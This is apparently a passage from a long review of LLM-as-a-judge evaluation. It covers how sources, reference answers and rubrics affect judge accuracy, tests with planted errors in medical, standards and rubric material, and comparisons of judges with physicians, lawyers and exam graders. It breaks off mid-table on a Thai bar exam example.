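Many criteria are about whether a response is faithful to a document, such as a patient's record or a contract. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot. Expertise in construction wouldn't have been enough to catch the error, because the reply was wrong about what the passages contained.

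*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Hosho, tested the same judges on the same material with and without its source. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people had labeled each claim as supported or not supported by a particular document. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the choice of judge made far less difference than having the document.

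The low scores are partly due to how the task is defined. A claim can be true and still be unsupported by a particular document, so even a judge that knew every fact would make mistakes without that document. The result is therefore weak evidence about domain knowledge, but good evidence that a better judge can't make up for a missing source. Even with the document, the scores are well short of perfect.

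The gain varied between tasks. It was only 0.025 on dialogue and 0.011 on the summarization task in HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated outputs. On translations from English into German and Russian, judges found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer errors when they saw the English. On RAGTruth, the collection that contains the house example, the source improved detection by 26 points when the team used a lenient rule to match the errors the judge reported to those people had marked, but lowered it by 3 under a strict rule. The LLM-AggreFact figures don't depend on such matching, since the judge only had to decide whether a claim was supported.

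Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 numerical predictions before the runs, though only in a private repository. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their targets and 50 were in the right direction. The main differences between judges with and without sources mostly held up, but most of the quantitative predictions the team derived from a theory of control systems failed.

Without a source, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged answers from HaluEval's question-answering task more accurately when it wasn't given the question. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, although the team had expected it to fall. It rejected 54% of the correct answers when it had the question and 20% when it had only the answer. The question may have led it to generate its own answer and use that as a key, but the two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

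### When a reference helps and when it harms

Evaluators who have a reference answer might give the judge that answer instead of the source, or give it both. Kumar and colleagues tested both options on the HaluEval questions, which have one correct answer each, and on FRANK, a collection of news summaries. The table shows the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge sees | HaluEval questions | FRANK summaries |
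| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the questions, judging was better with the reference than with the source. Part of this advantage is almost automatic, because a correct answer tends to repeat the reference, which makes it easy to pass. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was 88% with the reference and 85% with the source. The team added this experiment after its planned ones, but the results were nearly the same across three runs.

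On the summaries, giving the judge only a reference helped no more than giving it neither text, and adding a reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. With a reference, the judge found errors at least as well but wrongly flagged more of the accurate sentences. It flagged 31% of them with the article alone, 70% with both texts, and 85% with only the reference.

Suppose an article reports that a town will build a bridge for 4 million dollars and open it in 2028. The human-written reference summary mentions the cost, while a model's summary mentions the opening date instead. The date is correct, but a judge that compares the two summaries finds no support for it. The reference contains one acceptable selection of facts, and the judge treats it as a list of everything true. It is less clear why the judge relied on the reference even when it had the article. Kumar and colleagues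 suggest that comparing two short texts takes less effort than searching a long one.

However, the FRANK result comes from one collection and one judge, and telling the judge in the prompt that other summaries could be equally good might have reduced the damage.

### References that omit correct answers

Even questions with short factual answers can have incomplete keys, because the correct answer may have several names or may have changed since someone wrote the key. Feng and colleagues had people check 141 answers to such questions and found that exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. Judge models accept paraphrases more readily than exact matching does, but still tend to reject a right answer that the key doesn't include.

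Their remedy, FactForm, grades an answer using several kinds of evidence in a fixed order:

1. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer, so the answer can't influence the search.
2. The judge compares the answer with the references. A match earns full credit.
3. If there is no match, the note decides.
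4. If the note doesn't settle whether a different answer is right, the judge uses its own knowledge, and the answer gets 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" or 0 for "incorrect".

The judge fills in a form, and a program calculates the score from it and reduces it by a large amount if there is a material error. The judge's overall estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct counts for 10% of the final score.

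The team tested FactForm on 998 new answers, 400 of which people had checked. The next table compares FactForm with the best of eight conventional graders, a judge that gave a yes/no verdict using the references. Lower is better in every column, and balanced error is the average of the other two.

| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average shortfall on correct answers | Balanced error |
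| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no judge with references | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm gave much more credit to correct answers than the yes/no judge did, but also more credit to wrong ones. Its advantage came from answers that the collection's original, reference-based labels had marked wrong. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of those were right. On answers that the original labels had marked correct, the yes/no judge was more accurate, with a balanced error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244, which suggests that a complete and current answer key is hard to improve on.

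When the team removed the note, FactForm's balanced error rose only to 0.087, still lower than that of any judge with references alone. The form and the judge's own knowledge seem to have contributed more than the retrieved facts. That is plausible for English trivia questions, most of which a modern model can answer. Retrieval would probably matter more for questions about a rare drug, though only if the sources covered it. The team tested only short answers and Wikipedia.

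The improvement also depends on the judge, which is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main results. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm ranked answers better than the conventional graders did, but its balanced error was no lower than theirs.

### Judges that don't believe the key

An answer key helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by them. Each judge should have passed an answer that matched the wrong reference and failed one that gave the true answer, so a judge that failed everything would be right half the time.

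When randomly chosen wrong references replaced the correct ones on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference, because judges often rejected them. It hardly changed when the wrong reference agreed with the judge's own beliefs. The judges could evidently compare an answer with a reference, but they favored their own knowledge when the two conflicted.

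Larger judges were no better at following the answer key, and detailed instructions or worked examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Models that reason before they answer did much better. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2% and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%. So the problem is probably smaller with current judges.

Random replacements are an extreme test because they include absurd answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less when the wrong references were plausible, from 99.1% to 77.1%. But a correct key can also conflict with what a judge learned in training. If the British guideline on anaphylaxis changed the adrenaline dose in 2029, a judge trained earlier might fail answers that gave the new dose, even if the criterion stated it. Some resistance to the key is still useful, since in *No Free Labels* wrong references lowered judges'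 agreement with experts. FactForm normally accepts an answer that matches the key, but may still accept one that doesn't if other evidence supports it.

### Which passage the judge needs

The sources given to a judge need to match the question. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the passages for a different question, it found more of the real errors, but only because it flagged more of everything. False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the right passages. Mixing the right passages with ten irrelevant documents did much less harm and lowered detection by about 5 percentage points.

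The judge doesn't need the whole document. Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and false alarms rose slightly. An evaluator could therefore put a few sentences of a guideline into a criterion and lose little, as long as they are the right sentences.

The team also compared the effect of giving the judge a source with that of giving it a description of what counts as an error, which is close to the difference between facts and criteria. They tested every combination of source, description and question on 166 answers. The source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, while the description removed the most false alarms, about 3.6 per error-free answer. This analysis is suggestive at best, because the team chose it after a planned version failed and the counts depend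 on the lenient matching rule.

If no one has chosen a source in advance, the judge has to search for one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a case in which Qwen3-14B passed an answer that credited Steve Carell with a voice role, calling the credit "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict after a web search showed that the actor was Johnny Depp. Some searches return nothing relevant or too little to decide the question, and sometimes the judge has the evidence and still gets the verdict wrong.

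*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates failures of search from failures of judgment. In one condition, the collections were so small that a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Some verdicts were still wrong, and more elaborate search methods didn't improve accuracy. With a large collection, errors can also come from the search, since a judge can't use a passage that the search missed.

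### Matching the help to the criterion

The right material to give a judge depends on what could show whether an answer meets the criterion. In the next table, the first and third rows are based on fairly direct experiments. The other rows rely more on inference, because most of these studies graded whole answers.

| Criterion | What the judge needs |
| --- | --- |
| "Gives the correct dose" | The dose, in the criterion or in a key |
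| "Calculates the total correctly" | The total, or enough ability to work it out |
| "The summary is faithful to the article" | The relevant passages, but not another summary |
| "Recommends a suitable treatment" | A guideline, or a list of all suitable treatments |
| "Cites the decisive section" | The name of the section, and a rule for how much an omission costs |
| "Contains no false claims" | A source for each claim, and knowledge where no source exists |
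| "The proof is valid" | A more capable judge, with the official solution as an aid |

The choice also affects the cost, because someone has to write a dose or a total for each question, while a guideline can serve hundreds of questions on the same condition. With either one, a cheap model can do the grading. In Lin's study, when the judges had the full rubric, the two most expensive agreed with each other slightly less (ICC 0.813) than the two cheapest did (ICC 0.913).

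A more knowledgeable judge is worth paying for mainly for the cases in the last two rows, where no one can write down everything the judge will need. When an answer adds a false claim that neither the key nor the guideline covers, the judge must either know enough to doubt it or look up every claim in the answer, including the ones that sound right.

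## Tests with planted errors

It is hard to measure how often judges miss false claims in ordinary answers, because experts first have to find the false ones. Researchers can avoid this by planting errors. They change one thing in a sound answer, citation or rubric and see whether the judge notices. They already know what they changed, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand.

The method resembles mutation testing in software, where programmers insert bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them. The judge also has to grade the original, since a judge that flags everything would catch every planted error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore subtracts the share of originals the judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. This difference is h − f in the earlier calculation.

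Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, especially if whoever plants them knows the rubric. Farrow, Li and colleagues point out in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) that Chen and colleagues had a model write errors that contradicted the rubric they were testing, which makes it more likely that some criterion covers the error. Faults are also far more common in these tests than in most real work. Ghafouri estimates that if only 1% of cases contained a fault, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false alarms.

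### Reversed statements

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) damaged answers that a judge had already scored. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others, or added irrelevant text. They used HealthBench and WildBench, a test made up of general requests.

Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If scores and the share of damaged sentences both run from 0 to 1, reversing a tenth of the sentences lowered the score by about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 5 or 6 on WildBench. Irrelevant text lowered scores much less, and often had to affect more than 35% of sentences before the score fell by a quarter. This is partly a result of how rubrics work, since padding leaves the required content in place and few criteria penalize length, but *RubricRobustness* treats it as a blind spot.

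Planting an error by reversing a statement mostly tests the judge's reading comprehension. If an answer advises against doubling the warfarin dose and is edited to recommend doubling it, a judge with HealthBench's warfarin criterion only has to compare the edited advice with the criterion. The reversal would test medical knowledge if the criterion were "the advice is safe", but even then the edited advice may contradict the rest of the answer, and a judge could notice that without medical knowledge.

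Small judges can also fail at reading the answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had one model write two answers for each of about 500 HealthBench criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. The model that wrote the answers was also small, so some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

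When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. They expected it to change every time, but an answer that never mentions antibiotics can fail both the criterion "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and its opposite, so some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct.

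### Wrong doses and other clinical errors

A better test of knowledge is to change a fact but keep the text just as fluent. Farrow and colleagues did this with 13 types of clinical error. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions, and two models selected the errors that each answer could plausibly contain. Another model, which was not given the rubric, planted one error in each copy of an answer. A program limited the size of the edit; for example, a dosage error could remove or add only about six words or word fragments. A further model checked that the error was real and could affect care.

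Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair. In about 80% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The figure was 100% for wrong doses and wrong thresholds (numerical targets or cut-offs).

GPT-4.1 then graded all the originals and copies with the physicians' rubrics. A panel of three models judged whether any question-specific criterion concerned the altered content, and the last column of the table gives the share of faulty answers for which none did.

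| Planted error | Original ahead | Tie | Faulty copy ahead | No relevant criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to wait when care is needed | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |
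| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| All 13 types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 66% |

Wrong doses, which every reviewer considered important, lowered the score in only a fifth of pairs, mainly because the rubrics seldom mentioned the dose in question. It is easier for physicians to foresee that an answer should send someone with chest pain to hospital than to foresee which numbers it will include. On HealthBench Professional, a related test which uses clinicians' questions and has only about two criteria per question, 89% of pairs tied.

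Longer rubrics broke more ties on HealthBench, but the original answer beat the one with the planted error in 88% of untied pairs with the shortest rubrics and only 68% with the longest. Each irrelevant criterion gives the judge another chance to err at random. When GPT-4.1 regraded the same answers on another day, the result changed for 13% of pairs.

Relevant criteria helped, but less than one might expect. Farrow and colleagues scored each criterion by how often it favored the original, counting ties as half, so 50% is chance. Criteria that mentioned the altered drug scored 62% on dosage errors, and criteria shared between questions scored 51%. But a criterion can mention a drug without stating its dose, and the researchers didn't separate criteria that stated the dose from those that didn't.

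### Telling the judge what to look for

The team also tried narrow but ungrounded criteria that named the type of error, such as recommending the correct treatment with the wrong dosage. GPT-4.1 caught 30.8% of the planted dosage errors and 16.7% of the planted threshold errors. For each type, it flagged fewer than 2% of the originals.

In the earlier formula, h is about 0.99 and f is about 0.69 for doses. A criterion worth 8 of 40 points would therefore separate right and wrong answers by 6% of the total score, compared with 20% for a perfect judge. The judge may not have known the right doses, or may not have checked every number in a long answer. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

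The criterion for invented evidence seemed to work best, with 90.6% of these errors caught, but GPT-4.1 was evidently flagging studies it didn't recognize. When the team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 called 29 of them fabricated, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. This would make the criterion useless for any answer that cites recent research.

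Searching the web helped the same judge on pairs that had tied under the rubric. The judge split each answer into claims and looked up each one. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases, and found 87.5% of those claims unsupported. It also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had checked the originals for mistakes, so some of these flags may have been right.

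On a similar set of faulty answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable judge, ranked 63% of the dosage pairs correctly, counting ties as half, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1, but both were near 54% on thresholds. These two models and a third judge agreed with one another much more on question-specific criteria (kappas of 0.75 to 0.82) than on shared ones (0.31 to 0.61). This fits the idea that broad criteria leave more to the judge's own knowledge.

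### Wrong answers under three kinds of rubric

Farrow and colleagues tested that idea more directly with MedHallu, a collection of medical research questions that each have a correct answer and a convincing false one. They used 490 pairs of answers and three rubrics. The first rubric had 12 fixed criteria, including several on factual accuracy. For the second, a model wrote criteria for each question but was told to state general principles. The third was also specific to each question, but it had about 29 criteria and stated the expected facts. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, again counting ties as half.

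| Judge | Fixed criteria | Specific, few facts | Specific, with facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 62.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9% | 65.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 66.9% | 82.6% |

The gap between the best and worst judges was 21 percentage points with fixed criteria, but only 4 points with the facts in the rubric. Making the criteria specific without stating the facts (the middle column) barely helped the weaker judges and made GPT-4.1 considerably worse. Unlike the specific criteria, the fixed rubric included an instruction to check for factual errors, and GPT-4.1 knew enough to follow it.

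Qwen3-14B with fixed criteria ranked only 39.7% of the hardest pairs correctly, so it tended to prefer the false answer. For GPT-4.1 with the most detailed rubric, removing the criteria that stated facts lowered accuracy on these pairs from 79.2% to 66.2% and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

The detailed rubrics had an unusual advantage because the models that wrote them could read the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A simple language model that only checked whether each answer agreed with the abstract did about as well as the rubrics.

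### Errors in work on patient records

Ghafouri planted errors in the work of AI agents rather than in written advice. The agents used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system where they look up test results and order drugs. The 416 faulty runs included tenfold dose errors, swapped units, wrong drug codes and misreported results. Six openly available judge models looked for errors when given different amounts of evidence. The middle columns show the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged, separately for errors that changed the agent's final answer and errors that did not.

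| Judge sees | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

All four rows use an instruction to check each step. When the judge could see everything, replacing that instruction with a safety checklist or a general request to assess the run changed the results by at most 0.10, so the evidence available to the judge mattered far more than the level of detail in the instructions.

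With everything visible, judges caught 93% of the dose errors on average, many more than GPT-4.1 caught in the HealthBench answers. This was a much easier test of pharmacology, because the errors were tenfold, the runs were short, and all 18 errors involved potassium or magnesium. Even so, MedGemma 27B, a model trained for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. Every other judge caught all nine, including the general model of the same size from the same family.

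Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, although catching them takes the least medical knowledge. The judge caught 49% of them. It only has to compare a number in the agent's report with the number in the record. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that passed a faulty run, and in nine of them the judge had noted that the numbers differed but passed the run anyway.

### Citations to replaced documents

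Technical answers can also be wrong because they rely on a document that is no longer in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this kind of error using internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents called RFCs. An official index records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers did not need experts to label the answers.

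Each question asks which document specifies some technology as of a given date. For each of 48 replacements, the team wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

- **Fault.** The answer cites the old document after its replacement.
- **Control.** The answer cites the new document on the same date.
- **Date control.** The answer cites the old document, but the date is before the replacement existed.
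- **Decoy.** The answer cites an old document from another pair, which a newer one updated but did not replace.

A judge that objects to every old document would catch the fault but fail the date control, and one that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists would fail the decoy. An objection counted as a catch only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. This rule mattered most on the correct answers used as controls. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 but never claimed that the document had been replaced.

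The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. When they also had a correct line from the index, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the index would have caught them all.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught.

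| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning that record is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it still had both documents. The wording "no replacement recorded" hurt performance nearly as much as "in force", although it was literally true. A different random choice of deletions gave similar results.

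When the record was called an unverified note, or came with a warning that it omitted some replacements, the three larger judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of the 48 decoys with no record, none with the "in force" wording, and 8 again with the warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning mostly made judges rely on the texts again and didn't help them weigh the texts against the record.

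The judges left some faults unreported because of the reply format. When the team let them report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other judges rarely or never did.

Without the record, the judges seem to have relied more on similar titles than on knowledge of the standards. Every decoy they flagged had a title nearly identical to the newer document's. Gemma caught 29 of 33 faults when the old and new titles matched, but only 2 of 15 when they didn't. A judge that could recall which standards had replaced which would have relied less on the titles.

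These judges accepted a record that was wrong because it left something out, while those in Lee and colleagues' experiment often rejected a wrong reference answer. One possible explanation is that judges rely on supplied material when they have no confident answer of their own. If so, an outdated guideline would do the most harm on obscure subjects, where the judge is least able to detect the error.

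### Faults planted in the rubric

Aich and colleagues planted faults in the rubric itself. Their taxonomy of faults, RIFT, includes vague language and missing criteria as well as ungrounded verification. They made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a program introduce one kind of fault at a time. For ungrounded verification, this meant removing the expected values from a quarter, half or three quarters of the criteria.

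Claude Opus 4.8 then read 480 damaged rubrics and the 60 originals, and had to name the fault in each or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and gave "misalignment" with the task as the fault in about a third of all cases. A statistical classifier reached 75%, but it could compare each damaged rubric with its original, while Opus could not.

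Opus did not identify missing values in any of the 60 rubrics that had them, but this test measured whether it could recognize a bad rubric, not whether it could grade with one. Opus may have detected a fault and chosen another label, since the nine categories overlap. Even the classifier often confused missing values with vague language. A judge that failed to name the fault in "Totals are correct" could also still grade well by adding up the invoices.

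To measure how stripping the facts from criteria affects grading, researchers would have to give judges the same answers with the intact and the stripped criteria. Farrow and colleagues came closest to this test when they removed the fact-stating criteria from the MedHallu rubrics. But they deleted whole criteria, whereas stripping only the value from "States 0.5 mg intramuscularly" would leave "Gives the correct dose".

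## Comparisons with expert graders on real answers

Researchers who plant errors know what is wrong with each answer, but they have chosen the errors themselves. Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of professionals on real answers avoids this problem, and it is the usual way to justify using a judge. But professionals often disagree with one another. A judge's agreement with them means little unless we also know how often they agree among themselves and how much domain knowledge the criteria left graders to supply.

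### An early test with dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs, all without a rubric that stated facts.

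| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so GPT-4's margin above chance was roughly half the experts' margin. Telling it to act as a dietitian or psychologist added 4 percentage points, or one question in 25.

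Some of the disagreement came from GPT-4's lack of knowledge. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another because it didn't convey the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. In its explanations, GPT-4 often repeated details from the answers without identifying such faults. The rest of the disagreement was closer to a difference in taste. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that a patient could follow. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

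### GPT-4.1 and the physicians

The most widely cited comparison comes from HealthBench, which reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the same model responses and got 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 among the physicians themselves. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another.

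That is not as good as it sounds, because the physicians often disagreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report disagreement in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", both physicians must have said "met" in about 66% of cases and "not met" in about 12%. Comparing one physician's verdicts with the other's at those rates gives a macro-F1 of 0.68 and a kappa of only about 0.37. A program that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of 0.44.

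When two physicians split, a judge can match only one of them, which limits how well any judge can score. But a judge that matched every unanimous pair and marked every split case "not met" would still reach 0.86. The realistic limit is lower, because some pairs agree by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score largely to disagreement among physicians. The arithmetic supports this only in part, because GPT-4.1 may also have made mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

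The comparison also covers only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the statements in those criteria as factual, procedural or normative (about what a good response ought to do). The majority vote classified 70% as normative, although the models often disagreed. Physicians and GPT-4.1 were therefore mostly judging whether responses followed good practice, and only occasionally checking a medical fact.

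### Criteria that no physician checked

In Agnoli and colleagues' study of Google's AI summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria, or 85%, applied to a single conversation. The validation of GPT-4.1 didn't include any criteria of that kind. Conversation-specific criteria may be easier to grade, since many state what the answer should contain. In Farrow and colleagues' tests, judge models agreed with one another much more on question-specific criteria than on shared ones, though agreement doesn't show that their grades were correct.

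The summaries earned 84.2% of the available points on the shared criteria alone, but only 38.2% on all criteria. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content, and only 11% were for incorrect statements.

One shared criterion is that the response contains no factually incorrect information. GPT-4.1 marked it as met for 93.4% of the 861 summaries to which it applied. For a partly overlapping set of 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. GPT-4.1 found such a claim in 22.2% of the summaries for these questions, and in 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check.

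So GPT-4.1, reading the same text, often found nothing wrong when the criterion was broad but found a problem when the criterion named it. This would be expected if GPT-4.1 lacked the relevant fact or didn't think to check it. But both verdicts could also be right, because some harmful advice contains no false statement. Or GPT-4.1 may have been too quick to find the claim named in the criterion. A physician would have to read those summaries to decide between these explanations, and none did.

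### Why physicians disagree

If physicians disagreed mainly because medicine is uncertain, a rubric's writer could do little to reduce the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether uncertainty was the main cause, using labels that a separate group of physicians had given to some of the questions.

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
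| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty did not affect the odds that physicians would disagree. They can apparently agree that an answer handles an open question well. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, probably because each physician filled the gap differently. For example, whether an answer about a fever is good enough depends on whether the patient is an infant, and two physicians may picture different patients.

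Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The criterion the physicians were applying explains 4% to 7%, depending on the method. No medical specialty differed noticeably from any other, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the results. Physicians seemed to disagree just as often within their own specialty, but this test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

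Some of the unexplained part may come from physicians disagreeing with themselves, but we can't tell how much because no one graded the same case twice. In a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a borderline type of sample repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Some disagreement between judge models and physicians therefore has nothing to do with medical knowledge. Stating the patient's age in the question, or writing a criterion that covers both possibilities, would help the models and the physicians.

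### Lawyers and financial professionals

To choose a judge for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark every criterion for GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 legal and financial tasks. Three judge models marked the same criteria. The table gives each grader's average agreement with an expert.

| Grader | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
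| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two OpenAI judges did about as well as an expert, scoring higher on one measure and lower on the other. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

PRBench's rules require each criterion to contain everything a grader needs, so a judge could match the experts here without knowing much law or finance, and the experts had little chance to use what they knew. The result is good evidence that a cheap model can apply such criteria, but almost no evidence about whether it could recognize a legal error the rubric omits. Agreement among experts was also higher than on HealthBench's shared criteria (a macro-F1 of 0.81 against 0.68). More specific criteria are one likely reason, although the tasks and graders also differed.

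This comparison is fair because it measures both the AI judges and the experts against a single expert. Many legal studies don't do this. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a test in which AI judges had kappas of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys had a kappa of only 0.64 with one another. A majority is easier to agree with than an individual because it cancels out some individual mistakes, so the judges' higher kappas don't necessarily mean they grade better than the attorneys.

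To estimate the size of this advantage, suppose that half the criteria are truly met and that each attorney gives the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two attorneys then agree 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64, as in the study. The majority of three is right 97% of the time. A judge as accurate as one attorney would agree with that majority 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. The real judges had kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, so on these assumptions they were slightly less accurate than a single attorney.

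### What a rubric adds on real exams

Students' exam papers are a useful test because the mistakes in them occurred naturally. Nagl's review includes two studies that gave the same model different material for grading such exams.

In the first, GPT-5 graded 87 German law exam papers. Its agreement with the human graders was measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more. Without a sample solution or grading scheme, agreement was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both, it rose to 0.60 and 0.91. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution, but the same additions made GPT-5.1 worse.

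In the second study, GPT-5 graded 205 papers from four American law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without the professor's rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with a compressed version of it. Asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric did not improve the agreement, which is similar to what the RAND team found for essays.

Coarse criteria can also work if the judge has a reference solution. In a third study, a judge scored German case solutions on ten general criteria, with the reference solution for each case. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. When other researchers had open models grade criminal law papers with neither a solution nor a rubric, the correlation was close to zero. The models and papers differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with the experiments on answer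 keys.

A high correlation isn't enough for an exam, though. As Nagl points out, a judge that gave every paper three points too many would correlate perfectly with the examiner but would pass students who should fail.

### A missing section of Thai law

Graders sometimes disagree even when they all have the same facts, as they did on one of the disputed answers in the Thai bar examination study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues.

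The question concerned the authority of company directors. The candidate correctly concluded that a supplier could demand the price of a refrigerator from a company, and that another firm could claim damages from the same company. The candidate argued from Section 1023, a general rule about when changes of directors bind outsiders, and discussed good faith, but never cited Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that the model answer relies on.

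| Grader | Mark out of 10 | View of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable without the section |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good, with the section implied |
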